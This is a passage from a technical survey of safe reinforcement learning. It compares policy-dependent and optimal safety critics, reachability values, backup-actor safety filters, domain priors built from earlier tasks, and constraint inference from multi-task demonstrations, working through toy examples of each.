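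Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use the same definition and point out that with a safety discount of 1, the score is the probability that the policy ever fails. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that, for a fixed policy, a lower discount makes the score combine how likely failure is with how soon it comes. At a discount of 0.9, a certain fall in three steps scores 0.9³ = 0.729, the same as an 81% chance of falling on the next step if the agent is otherwise safe. Distant failures add little to the score, so a certain fall in 22 steps would score 0.098 and pass a limit of 0.1.

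No reward appears in this equation, but the policy does, because it determines a′. On the three-step ledge, suppose that the agent stays now and leaves with probability θ at each later step. The score for staying then satisfies

Q_safe(stay) = 0.9[0.729θ + (1 − θ)Q_safe(stay)],

and solving this for different values of θ gives:

| Chance of leaving at each later step | Score for staying now |
|---:|---:|
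| 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.66 |

Leaving scores 0.73 whatever the policy does later. If the limit is 0.3, a critic trained on a careful policy rates staying as safe and leaving as unsafe, but a critic trained on a policy that leaves 10% of the time rates both as unsafe. The effect is stronger with no safety discount, because even a policy that leaves once in a million steps is certain to fall eventually, so staying scores 1.

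Learned safety values depend on the task because its reward shapes the policy that the critic evaluates. With a penalty of 5, the best policy in Task A always stays and the best policy in Task B always leaves. An accurate critic gives staying a score of 0 under the Task A policy and 0.66 under the Task B policy. Reusing the Task A critic in Task B would keep the agent safe, but reusing the Task B critic in Task A would block the agent from staying.

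The same problem can arise within a single task. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that data from early, random policies can make the critic too pessimistic, because reckless actions often follow cautious ones. They therefore train the critic on a policy that avoids any action with a score above the limit. On the ledge, once leaving scores above the limit, the policy always stays, and the score for staying falls to 0. The scores still depend on the policy, but using them to exclude actions makes that policy safer.

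### Constraints that are accurate only near one policy

What an agent learns about danger also depends on which states it has visited. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe study this with an agent that has a nominal policy, the one it would follow if nothing were dangerous. The agent learns a set of permitted state-action pairs, and in each state it takes the permitted action closest to its nominal one.

The agent can behave as well as if it knew the whole viable set with much less information. The set of permitted pairs must include the safe action closest to the nominal one. It must also exclude the critical set, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe's term for the unsafe pairs that start in the kernel and are at least as close to the nominal action as the closest safe action is. They prove that if the permitted set includes the closest safe action, excluding the critical set is necessary and sufficient for the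 agent to choose correctly throughout the kernel. The permitted set can contain other unsafe pairs, or omit other safe ones, without changing what the agent does.

For example, suppose that a hovering craft can choose any thrust from 0 to 1, and that only thrusts of 0.4 or more are safe at its current height. If the nominal thrust is 0.3, the closest safe thrust is 0.1 away, so the critical set at this height runs from 0.2 up to, but not including, 0.4. The agent could wrongly believe that a thrust of 0.1 is safe and never act on that belief, because 0.4 is closer to the nominal thrust. But if a new task changed the nominal thrust to 0.1, the agent would choose that thrust immediately and later crash.

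This is efficient while the policy stays the same. The agent keeps trying unsafe actions near its nominal ones until it learns to exclude them, so following the nominal policy explores the critical set without a special exploration method. In the hovering-craft simulation with 196 samples, the learned actions differed from the best safe ones by an average of 2% of the action range, and by at most 10%. The agent still underestimated the viable set by 43%.

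Massiani, Heim and Trimpe repeated the simulation with a nominal policy that chose actions at random. The critical set then included every unsafe pair that starts in the kernel, so the agent had to learn the entire boundary. After 197 samples, its estimate of the viable set was only 9% too small. Both simulations used the same dynamics, failure states and learning algorithm, and almost the same number of samples, so the difference came mainly from which states the agent visited under each policy.

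An agent that reused the first constraint with another policy could therefore be blocked from taking many safe actions. This error is less dangerous than permitting unsafe actions, and it was likely because the first simulation started from a cautious estimate. If an agent starts by assuming that most actions are safe, the untested part of its constraint may permit actions that lead to failure. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe note that the critical set changes with the policy, but do not establish how many more samples a changing policy would need.

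A critic can have the opposite gap if it learns only from cautious behaviour. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A safety filter checked each action the task policy proposed and, if necessary, replaced it with a similar action that the critic rated as safe enough. The usual training method fills the replay buffer with actions from a policy optimised only for safety. That policy may never grip the bag, so the critic is trained on few examples of the actions the filter will have to check.

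To fix this, Nakamura and colleagues took half of the training data from the safety policy and half from the task policy. They tested the filter on a real robot arm following a fixed lifting motion that always spilled the sweets when unfiltered. With a critic trained only on the safety policy's data, the filter behaved erratically and the robot spilled the sweets in 20% of trials. Mixing the data reduced the number of failures. They plot ten trajectories for each method, so 20% probably means only two spills.

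In a separate test with 60 trials per method, the robot lifted the bag safely 80% of the time with their filter and 38% of the time with one that switched abruptly to the safety policy. The test compared ways of correcting an action, so this larger difference is not evidence for mixing the data. The difference also depended on making the critic's scores change smoothly.

The mixed data improve the critic for one task. In the half that comes from the task policy, Nakamura and colleagues also take the next action from that policy, so the critic's targets depend on the policy's later behaviour. A task that requires the robot to drag the bag or turn it over would need its own data.

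### Safety values without task reward

The viable set does not depend on the task, but it is a yes-or-no property, which gives an agent no warning as it approaches the boundary. *A Learnable Safety Measure* therefore counts how many safe actions are available. The safety measure Λ(s) is the number of actions in state s that keep the agent inside the kernel, or the size of that set of actions if they are continuous. For a state-action pair, the measure is that of the next state:

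Λ(s, a) = Λ(s′).

A pair is in the viable set exactly when this number is above zero. In state 3 of the toy spaceship, only one action avoids failure, so Λ is 1. On the ledge, safe ground also has one safe action, so staying has measure 1 and leaving has measure 0 in both Task A and Task B.

An agent can learn the measure without a model of the dynamics. After each action, it records 0 if it has failed, and otherwise records its current estimate of how many safe actions the next state offers. On the ledge, the last position gets a 0 first, then the position before it, and finally the action of leaving. With finitely many states and actions, the estimates for all unsafe state-action pairs converge to 0 under unlimited random sampling. The estimates for safe pairs converge to their true values only if they start at least that high, and these high starting estimates encourage the agent to try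 dangerous actions.

The practical version keeps two estimates of the viable set, an optimistic one to update the measure and a cautious one to choose actions. Within the cautious set, it tries the actions it is least certain about. In simulations of a hovering craft and a running robot with a springy leg, the agent closely approximated the viable set after 250 and 500 samples, respectively. It failed on 8% of the samples in both cases, or about 20 and 40 times. The craft started from a deliberately poor estimate, so these figures are not directly comparable with the four failures in the later hovering-craft study. But they illustrate the failures that generally come with learning about actions the current task does not need.

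*A Learnable Safety Measure* also proposes keeping a safety margin by choosing only state-action pairs with a measure above some level λ, and claims that an agent could maintain this margin forever. This is true for λ = 0 but not in general. For example, if a state has three safe actions that all lead to a state with only one, the agent cannot keep the measure above 2. It could still avoid failure, but without the intended margin.

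Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, takes another approach. It uses a harm function h(s), which is positive in failure states and zero or negative elsewhere, and records the worst harm on the whole trajectory instead of adding up rewards. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the equation for any fixed policy in a deterministic system:

V_h(s) = max{h(s), V_h(s′)}.

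The worst harm from now on is either the harm in the current state or the worst harm afterwards. This value still depends on the policy. The optimal reachability value removes that dependence by assuming that the agent always chooses the safest action from then on. For state-action pairs, its equation is

Q_h(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′)}.

*Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses the term "optimal feasible action set" for the actions with an optimal value of zero or less. For states inside the kernel, this set is the same as the viable set.

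On the ledge, let h be 1 after the fall and −1 everywhere else. The optimal value of staying is −1 and the value of leaving is 1. The cut-off is 0 in both tasks and for a ledge of any length, because this equation has no discounting and no reward to offset the harm.

The same change works for the probability critic. If it uses the smallest score over all next actions instead of the average over the policy's actions, staying scores 0 and leaving scores 0.729 in any task. This optimal safety critic estimates the risk that remains if the agent takes a given action and then behaves as safely as possible.

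This assumption can mislead when outcomes are random. Suppose a shortcut has a 1% chance of a fall and otherwise returns the agent to safe ground. Without discounting, an optimal critic scores the shortcut at 0.01 every time, so a limit of 1% always allows it. After 100 shortcuts, the agent has a 63% chance of having fallen. A critic for the agent's actual policy would count the later shortcuts too, so it estimates that policy's total risk better, but it is harder to reuse than an optimal critic. This trade-off disappears in a deterministic environment with a limit of zero, because an agent that takes only viable actions never accumulates risk.

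*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a different reason for evaluating the current policy. Solving for the optimal safety value identifies the largest safe set, but the resulting policy only minimises harm and ignores the task. The paper's method trains a single policy for both safety and the task, so it uses that policy's safety value. The alternative is to train a separate policy for each.

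### Training an optimal critic with a backup actor

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, separate the two jobs. Their method assumes deterministic but unknown dynamics and trains four neural networks:

1. The backup actor learns to choose the action with the lowest predicted harm in each state.
2. The safety critic learns the optimal reachability value. Its target uses the backup actor's choice in the next state, instead of the task policy's choice.
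3. The filter changes a proposed action as little as possible while bringing its predicted harm below zero.
4. The task policy learns from task reward alone, but the filter corrects its actions before the robot carries them out.

The critic's target is

(1 − γ_h)h(s) + γ_h·max{h(s), Q_h(s′, backup action)},

where γ_h is a safety discount. The discount makes learning more manageable but changes the answer. With h equal to 1 after the fall and −1 elsewhere, and γ_h = 0.9, leaving a ledge of k steps has a value of −1 + 2(0.9)ᵏ. For three steps this is 0.46, so the critic correctly rates leaving as unsafe. For seven steps it is −0.04, and the critic rates leaving as safe even if it has learned its target perfectly. Raising γ_h to 0.99 postpones this error until the ledge has 69 steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that discounting can shift the values, and do not claim that the learned critic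 guarantees safety.

In one test, a point has to keep its position between −1 and 1, with limits on its acceleration and braking. The reward is highest at −2 and 2, outside the safe region. From starting states where safety was possible, the method avoided every violation and earned a higher return than the other methods that stayed safe. The results of a method that used the safety value of its own policy varied widely across three training runs.

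To test whether the filter depended on the policy it was trained with, Zhang and colleagues froze the filter and trained a new task policy through it. The new policy was safe in 99.98% of episodes and had almost the same return as the original. In a second environment, where a simulated car drives in a circle, the new policy was safe in every episode, with a slightly lower return. These results are evidence that the filter can work with more than one policy. However, the reward was unchanged, so the new policies probably proposed similar actions, and the test does not show that the filter would work for a new task.

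The critic's safety estimates still depended on which policies supplied the training data, even though its equation contains no policy. During training, the robot sometimes follows the backup actor so that the critic can learn what happens after the actions in its targets. When Zhang and colleagues replaced these trajectories with more data from the filtered task policy, the point robot's average safety rate fell from 100% to 84%, with large differences between runs. For a simulated humanoid robot, they also discouraged the backup actor from choosing actions unlike those in the replay buffer, because the critic's predictions for unfamiliar actions are unreliable.

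The method also has its own penalty weight. The filter's objective combines predicted harm with the distance between the original and corrected actions, and the weight on harm increases during training. Halving the maximum weight had almost no effect, but cutting it to a quarter reduced the point's safety rate to 0.01%. Doubling every task reward would not directly change the balance between harm and distance, because the filter's objective does not include reward. But a task that led the policy to propose more dangerous actions could require larger corrections, and so a larger weight.

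An optimal critic also depends on what counts as failure. In the humanoid experiments, Zhang and colleagues counted entering a protected area, such as the space around a person, as a failure, but did not count falling as one. After a strong push, the robot sometimes gave up its balance to fall away from the area. That was correct under this definition of failure, but the same critic would be a poor guide for a later task in which the robot also had to stay upright.

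### What each quantity depends on

The table describes exact quantities in a deterministic environment. Learned estimates of them can also depend on the data. The local penalty is the smallest penalty that makes an unsafe action worse than the best safe action, and the multiplier is the value needed to meet a given cost limit.

| Quantity | Task reward | Policy | Dynamics | Failure states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
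| Local penalty | Yes | No, if later actions are optimal | Yes | Yes |
| Penalised value | Yes | No, if later actions are optimal | Yes | Yes |
| Safety critic for the current policy | Only through the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal safety critic | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lagrange multiplier | Yes | Only while learning | Yes | Yes |

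## Deriving penalties from actions that are bad in several tasks

A penalised value combines danger with task reward, in a mixture that varies by task. An agent that has learned several tasks in the same environment can compare them to find actions that are bad in several of them. For example, walking into a wall is a mistake whether a robot is heading for the kitchen or the lift, but turning left may be wrong for only one of those tasks. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) uses such comparisons to build a safety prior, which is safety information from earlier tasks that guides exploration on a new one. Unlike CPO and the Lagrangian methods, this approach needs no separate cost function, because it relies on the penalties already present in the earlier tasks.

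The agent starts with the optimal Q-functions of N known tasks in the same environment.

### From Q-values to a prior

In Karimpanal and colleagues' main experiment, an agent moves up, down, left or right through a grid. It loses 0.1 for each ordinary move and earns 1 for reaching its goal, which ends the episode. If it walks into an obstacle, it loses 1 and stays where it was. The discount factor is 0.95. Ignoring a little random noise in the movements, the optimal value of a position n steps from the goal is 3 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ − 2.

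Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with a wall to the north, and the goals of the four known tasks are 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps to the east. The method has to determine whether going north is an action to avoid in general.

**Undesirability.** For each known task i, the agent calculates how much worse the action is than the best one available:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − max Qᵢ(s, a′).

This is the advantage under the optimal policy, so it is never positive. Dividing by the value of the best action puts the tasks on a common scale:

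wᵢ(s, a) = |Aᵢ(s, a) / max Qᵢ(s, a′)|.

**Consistency.** The agent then converts the N scores into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

wᵢ′ = exp(wᵢ) / [exp(w₁) + … + exp(w_N)].

For the wall, this gives:

| Steps to goal | Value of best action | Value of going north | Score wᵢ | Share wᵢ′ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.05 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.85 | −0.19 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
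| 3 | 0.71 | −0.33 | 1.46 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.57 | −0.46 | 1.80 | 0.36 |

The normalised entropy of the shares,

H = −(w₁′ log w₁′ + … + w_N′ log w_N′) / log N,

is 1 if all the shares are equal and close to 0 if one task has nearly everything. Here it is 0.97, so the four tasks largely agree.

The method selects a state-action pair if H times the mean score exceeds a threshold t. Here the mean score is 1.38 and the product is 1.34, which is above the threshold of 0.5 that Karimpanal and colleagues used in the grid.

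**Inferred reward.** Rearranging the recursion for optimal Q-values recovers the immediate reward:

rᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a) − γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′).

An agent that walks into the wall stays in the same cell, so the inferred reward for the nearest goal is −0.05 − 0.95 × 1 = −1. The inferred reward is also −1 for the other three tasks. If the Q-functions are only approximately optimal, the inferred rewards are approximate too.

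The pseudo-reward r_P is the average of the inferred rewards, weighted by the shares wᵢ′. The method caps its absolute value at 1 and assigns 0 to every pair it did not select. For the wall, r_P is −1.

The agent learns the prior Q-function by running ordinary Q-learning on these pseudo-rewards, as if they belonged to a separate task. In the corridor, the prior value of going north converges to −1. The other three directions have prior values of 0 if they are free and lead to no unavoidable penalty.

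**Blocking** applies when the agent is about to explore with an action whose prior value is below the average for that state. The agent rejects the action with probability ρ and then draws at random until it finds one at or above the average. The average here is −0.25, so the agent can reject only north. Karimpanal and colleagues set ρ at 0.95 rather than 1 because Q-learning is only guaranteed to converge if every state-action pair keeps some chance of being tried.

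The agent can learn the prior from the same experience it collects for a new task, so the prior requires no extra interaction with the environment. But the inferred reward depends on the next state s′, so the agent must have walked into the wall at least once to learn what happens. Karimpanal and colleagues therefore require the agent to explore enough of the state-action pairs. If a collision would cause serious damage, the experience would have to come from a simulator or from records of the earlier tasks.

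### Weaknesses in the consistency test

Entropy is supposed to prevent a large penalty for an action that is bad in only one task. The softmax makes this protection weak because it gives even a score of zero a substantial share. With scores of (1, 0, 0, 0), the shares are 0.48, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17, and the entropy is about 0.91. That is nearly as high as for the wall, although the action is optimal in three of the four tasks.

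The selection score then depends mostly on the mean score. For (1, 0, 0, 0) the mean is 0.25, so the selection score is 0.23. For (2, 0, 0, 0) the entropy falls to 0.66, but the mean doubles and the selection score rises to 0.33. Karimpanal and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25 in one of their experiments. At that threshold, one task is enough to mark an action as bad if its score is between about 1.1 and 3.4. At a threshold of 0.5, one task out of four is never enough, but two can be, since scores of (2, 2, 0, 0) give 0.76.

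The test can also miss an action that every task penalises. Suppose the fourth goal in the corridor is 8 steps away instead of 4. The best action in that task then has a value of only 0.095, and dividing by this small number raises the score for hitting the wall to 10.6. The softmax assigns almost all the weight to this task, so the entropy falls to 0.002 and the selection score is less than 0.01. The method therefore does not select hitting the wall, although the penalty for hitting it is 1 in all four tasks.

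Karimpanal and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold between 0 and |(r_min − r_max)/r_max|, which they say is the largest possible mean score. This upper limit is 2 in their grid. The score of 10.6 exceeds it because their calculation assumes that the score is largest when the best action is worth as much as possible, and leaves out best actions worth almost nothing. The score is undefined if the best action is worth exactly 0, as staying on safe ground is in Task A on the ledge.

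Making the shares proportional to the scores, instead of using a softmax, would fix most of these problems. Scores of (1, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0) would both have an entropy of 0, and the wall with one distant goal would have a selection score of about 2.2. This change would not help when the best action is worth exactly 0. In that case, it would be better to divide by a fixed scale, such as the range of rewards.

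### How much a good prior reduces risk

Karimpanal and colleagues compare their rule with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. If one of |A| actions is unsafe, the agent has an ε/|A| chance of picking it at random at each step.

Let C be the correctness of the prior, the probability that it recognises the unsafe action. When it does, the agent avoids that action. When it doesn't, the agent excludes some other action by mistake and picks among the remaining |A| − 1, one of which is the unsafe one. With probability 1 − ρ the agent ignores the prior altogether. The probability of an unsafe exploratory action is therefore

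ερ(1 − C)/(|A| − 1) + ε(1 − ρ)/|A|,

and dividing by ε/|A| gives the share of the original risk that remains:

1 − ρ(|A|C − 1)/(|A| − 1).

With four actions and ρ = 0.95, the formula gives:

| Correctness of the prior | Remaining risk |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 119% |
| 0 | 132% |

The prior does harm when C is below 1/|A|, the accuracy of guessing. If the prior always excludes a safe action, the agent chooses among three actions instead of four, so its chance of picking the unsafe one rises from a quarter to a third. A high ρ increases this harm because the agent relies on the bad prior more often.

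The theorem defines an action as unsafe if its value in the ideal prior, learned without error, is below the average for the state. The theorem therefore concerns how well the agent follows the prior that the known tasks would produce, and leaves open whether that prior reflects the actual dangers. It also covers only exploratory actions. If the agent mistakes a dangerous action for the best one, it takes that action without any check.

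### Experiments in three kinds of environment

The main experiment used a 21 × 24 grid from earlier research on reusing policies. Four tasks with different goals had already been solved, and the agent had to learn to reach a fifth goal. It practised for 2,000 episodes, each starting from a random cell and lasting up to 500 steps, and the results are averages over ten trials. Most of the state-action pairs the method selected were collisions with obstacles, which is encouraging, but it may still have missed many possible collisions.

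Karimpanal and colleagues added the prior to ordinary Q-learning and to PRQ-learning, which reuses the policies of earlier tasks. Both algorithms learned better and had fewer collisions with the prior than without it. The difference was largest at the start, when an agent explores most. They also outperformed OPS-TL, a method for choosing which old policy to reuse.

The remaining baseline, PI-SRL (García and Fernández), starts from a policy known to be safe and compares each new situation with stored cases. It initially performed slightly better than the agents with a prior, but its policy was so cautious that it hardly improved over the 2,000 episodes.

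The comparison with PRQ-learning is the most informative because both versions had the old policies, and the prior still helped. Ordinary Q-learning uses nothing from the four earlier tasks, so almost any use of them could have given the prior an advantage. The comparisons omit a simpler baseline, an agent that keeps a list of the moves that incurred a penalty of 1. Since the pseudo-reward only reconstructs rewards that the agent once received, such a list could have helped it avoid the same walls without any of these calculations. The method is more useful when the old Q-functions are available but the reward records are not.

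Karimpanal and colleagues also tested the method in Safety Gym and Island Navigation. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced Island Navigation, a small grid in which a robot has to reach a goal without entering the surrounding water. Entering the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. At every step, the robot observes its distance to the nearest water cell, which is enough information to avoid the water even while learning.

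Standard agents have no mechanism for using the distance to the water as a constraint. *AI Safety Gridworlds* trained two such agents for a million steps, Rainbow (an improved DQN) and A2C (an algorithm that learns a policy directly). Both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times. The distance did help a DQN when *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) included it in the agent's state and penalised the agent for entering the water. The agent learned low Q-values for cells beside the water, explored efficiently and found an optimal policy.

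A domain prior uses solved tasks to identify unsafe actions, so it doesn't need a distance signal. Karimpanal and colleagues report that their method explored more safely than established algorithms in these environments, too. Safety Gym is the harder test because its robots have continuous actions. The rule for blocking actions requires an average over every action the robot could take. This is simple to compute with four directions but has to be approximated with a continuous range of motor commands. The theorem on unsafe exploration covers only discrete actions.

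### Four altered grids

The experiments so far changed the goal but not the obstacles. To test whether a prior is useful when the environment changes, Karimpanal and colleagues made four new versions of the original grid. They added or removed obstacles in three of them, and in the fourth they moved most obstacles two cells up and two to the right. For each version, they learned one new prior from scratch and another starting from the old prior, then compared the temporal-difference error, the gap between a Q-value and its Q-learning target.

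Starting from the old prior gave much lower initial errors in the three grids with added or removed obstacles, but raised the initial error slightly in the shifted grid. Errors fell with further learning in all four grids, whether or not the agent started from the old prior. Karimpanal and colleagues conclude that the prior is transferable "to some extent" but not in general.

Counting the mistakes explains why shifting is so much worse. Suppose that the old grid has 100 dangerous state-action pairs. A prior learned from scratch starts with every value at 0, so it is wrong about exactly the pairs that are dangerous in the new grid. The old prior is wrong about dangers that have appeared and about dangers that have gone:

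| Change | Mistakes from scratch | Mistakes with the old prior |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 dangers added | 120 | 20 |
| 20 dangers removed | 80 | 20 |
| All obstacles shifted, 20 dangers still in place | 100 | 160 |

If the number of dangers stays the same, the old prior starts with fewer mistakes only if more than half of the dangers have not moved. The obstacles in the shifted grid kept their shapes and sizes, but the prior cannot use this similarity because it stores a value for each cell and direction.

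The experiment measured errors in learning the prior, not collisions. The temporal-difference error combines mistakes that may cause a collision, such as a new obstacle missing from the prior, with mistakes that only cause a detour, such as a vanished obstacle still marked as dangerous. A lower error therefore does not guarantee safer exploration. Correcting the prior also requires Q-functions that are accurate in the new grid, which the agent does not have until it has solved some tasks there. Other safety methods have more general limits when they are reused under changed dynamics.

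### Useless actions and dangerous ones

The main objection to the method is that an action can be bad for every known task without being dangerous. Suppose the agent is far from any obstacle and the four known goals lie 5, 6, 7 and 8 steps to the east. Going west is harmless but takes the agent further from all of them, so its selection score is 0.92, above the threshold of 0.5. Going north or south also adds a step to every route and gets the same score.

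The inferred pseudo-reward for each of these harmless moves is −0.1, which is its true reward, compared with −1 for hitting a wall. But the blocking rule ignores this difference because it depends only on whether an action's prior value is below average. With prior values of 0 for east and −0.1 for the other three directions, the average is −0.075, so the rule treats those three moves like collisions. The agent then goes west on about 1% of its exploratory steps instead of 25%. If the new goal is to the west, the prior makes the task much harder without preventing any accidents.

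Using more varied tasks reduces this problem. If there is a known goal in each direction, every harmless move is useful for at least one goal, while moving into a wall is still bad for all of them. The designer needs enough tasks to make each safe action worthwhile in at least one, which is hard in a large environment. Inferring constraints from demonstrations has the same ambiguity, because a place that competent people never visit may be dangerous or just out of their way.

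Some actions can be excluded without loss because the environment itself makes them useless. *Inapplicable Actions Learning for Knowledge Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a classifier alongside the policy to predict which actions are inapplicable in a given state, such as opening a door where there is none. Excluding these actions speeds up learning. The classifier can be reused in other tasks and in similar environments, provided the environments share some of their actions and the features that make an action inapplicable. Going west on open ground is not an inapplicable action, since it has an effect and a later task may need it.

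Other methods use past tasks to encourage actions instead of blocking them. *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics* (2021) describes one by Rosman and Ramamoorthy that makes an agent more likely to choose whatever earlier policies chose in the same state. Such a prior records only which actions past policies took, so an action that none of them took becomes unlikely whether it would have caused a brief delay or destroyed the robot. Q-values also show how much an action would have reduced the return.

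Karimpanal and colleagues tried a similar reversal of their own method, comparing each action with the worst one available to find actions that are good in every task. It worked in a grid where all the tasks had an extra reward of 0.2 in the same cell. They warn that following such a prior greedily would often limit exploration and lead to poor learning, and they consider avoiding bad actions the more practical use.

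### Dangers that the prior misses

The opposite error, missing a dangerous action, is more serious. It happens when the action does not lower the return in the known tasks, because their Q-functions then do not show the danger. In the original version of the grid, for example, hitting an obstacle brought a reward of 0. If ordinary moves also bring 0, a collision only delays the agent by one step. The collision's score is then 1 − γ = 0.05 in every task, far below the threshold, so its inferred reward is 0. The prior would contain no trace of the obstacles, though they are in the same places and would damage a real robot just as badly. Karimpanal and colleagues added the penalty of 1 because the original rewards did not punish collisions. Their method can extend a penalty to new tasks only if a designer included it in the old ones.

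The ledge example shows a different problem, caused by penalties that arrive late. Suppose staying on safe ground earns 1 per step in one known task and 0.5 in another. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 10 in the first task and 5 in the second. If the ledge is three steps long and the fall carries a penalty of 20, leaving safe ground is worth −11.9 in both. Leaving is therefore much worse than staying in both tasks, and its selection score is about 2.2.

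The next step undoes this because it uses the immediate reward as the inferred reward. The first step onto the ledge earns 1, so the pseudo-reward for leaving is +1. The fall never enters the prior because it is the only action available to an agent on the ledge. That makes it the best action there, with an undesirability of 0, so the method does not select it and gives it the default pseudo-reward of 0.

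Leaving then has a prior value of 1, and staying has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the agent could still leave on the next step. The average is 0.95, so the rule blocks staying and steers the agent onto the ledge.

This happens because, when failure is unavoidable and the known tasks agree on the best remaining action, that action always has an undesirability of 0, however bad its outcome. The prior can therefore reflect the danger only through the reward for the unsafe state-action pair itself. This was not a problem in the grid experiment, because a collision brings an immediate penalty of 1. It would be a problem for delayed failures, such as when a car can no longer stop in time to avoid a crash.

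One fix is to use the advantage as the pseudo-reward. Leaving has an advantage of −21.9 in one task and −16.9 in the other, so with the cap of 1 its pseudo-reward would be −1. The prior value of staying would be 0, and the rule would block leaving. But the advantage also includes the return an agent loses by taking a harmless detour, so this change would make it harder to tell useless actions from dangerous ones.

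### Checking the state before the action

Doan et al. (2025) build on these priors with a two-stage method, motivated by a weakness in the below-average rule. Unless all the actions in a state have exactly equal prior values, at least one is below the average, so the rule blocks an action even in a state where nothing is dangerous. When a neural network estimates the values, small errors make exact equality unlikely, so the rule will block harmless actions in almost every state.

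The proposed remedy adds a check on the state, so that the agent rejects actions only where the state itself appears risky. The agent could then go west on open ground even if the prior gave that direction a slightly lower value. The comparison between actions would still apply near an obstacle.

Doan et al. tested this in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid environments, on tasks where the agent has to avoid lava. An agent that used the domain prior alone earned no reward. It had fewer safety violations than the two-stage method, but an agent that never completes its task can keep its violations low simply by staying away from the lava. Its lower count is therefore weak evidence of how well the prior identified the danger.

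## Inferring constraints from demonstrations of several tasks

A domain prior can extract only the penalties that a designer included in the earlier tasks. If nobody has written down what is forbidden, an agent may still be able to infer it from demonstrations by people who know. This approach, called constraint inference, assumes that an expert who passes up reward probably had a reason. An early method, in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), takes the reward as known and looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely.

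### Why one task is not enough

If staying on safe ground beside the ledge earns 0.3 per step, an expert earns more reward by staying than by leaving. She would then stay even if falling were harmless, so her staying is not evidence of danger. In Task A, where staying earns nothing, an expert who stays gives up 2.71 in reward. Only an observer who knows the rewards can treat that as evidence that leaving is forbidden.

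Even when an expert gives up reward, several sets of constraints can usually explain the behavior. Suppose the shortest route to shelf 1 in a storeroom crosses floor tiles a, b and c, and the expert takes a longer route. At least one of the three tiles must be forbidden, which leaves seven possible combinations. A fourth tile, d, is far from any quick route to shelf 1, so it may or may not be forbidden, which doubles the number of combinations to 14.

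The expert then goes to shelf 2 and walks over a and d. Both tiles must be allowed, so three possibilities remain: only b is forbidden, only c is forbidden, or both are. The shortest route for a third errand might cross b but not c. If the expert takes it, b is allowed, so c must be forbidden. If she avoids it, b is forbidden and c remains uncertain.

A cautious learner could forbid every tile it has not seen the expert use. It would stay safe, but after watching only the first errand, it could not take the route over a and d to shelf 2.

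### A game between a learner and a constraint chooser

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat constraint inference as a game between two programs. The learner looks for a rewarding policy that obeys the current constraint, and the constraint chooser looks for a constraint that the learner violates more than the expert does. With π_E as the expert's policy and J as the expected total over an episode, the game is

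max over c and λ > 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

Each round has two steps:

1. The learner solves a constrained problem with the current cost function c, adjusting the multiplier λ as it goes. The cost limit is the expert's own cost under c, so the expert's behaviour is always permitted.
2. The constraint chooser compares the expert with all the learner's policies so far, and raises the cost of whatever the learners do more often than the expert.

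In the storeroom, the learner first walks straight over a, b and c, and the constraint chooser penalizes those tiles. The learner then tries the next shortest route, and the two keep alternating until the learner behaves like the expert. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this alternation between updating the policy and updating the constraint as the general pattern in the field.

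For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that one of the learned constraints leads to a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert. That policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by at most an error that shrinks with more rounds. The proof doesn't require the learned constraint to be the true one, or the expert to be optimal.

That guarantee covers only the demonstrated task. Many learning algorithms reward random actions, so the learner occasionally visits every place it can reach. The constraint chooser then does best by forbidding every place the expert did not visit, including places the learner might need to visit for a new task.

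The multi-task version has one learner per task and a single constraint that all of them must obey. The tasks share their dynamics and differ only in their known rewards. The constraint must be one that every expert satisfied, so it cannot forbid a tile that any of them needed to cross. Each task also has its own multiplier, since the penalty needed to deter the same action varies with the task.

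### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which a learned constraint is safe for new rewards. The first is a geometric condition for identifying the constraint exactly. Each policy can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair, where each coordinate is how often the policy uses that pair. The policies whose cost equals the limit lie on a flat surface in that space, and enough experts on the surface determine its position. Each expert must be optimal for its own task and able to earn more reward by violating the constraint. The lemma requires as many experts as there are state-action pairs, so a grid with 100 cells and four moves per cell would need 400 suitably different experts.

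The lemma is slightly too strong. It compares the experts only with each other, and they all take the same number of steps, so adding a constant to the cost of every pair leaves the differences between their totals unchanged. Also using the fact that each expert's total cost equals the limit of zero removes this ambiguity.

The second condition is statistical and less demanding. It assumes that old and new tasks are drawn at random from the same distribution, and that the learner picks the constraint from a finite set of candidates. With enough tasks, a policy trained on a new reward under the learned constraint is, on average, almost as safe and almost as rewarding as an expert's.

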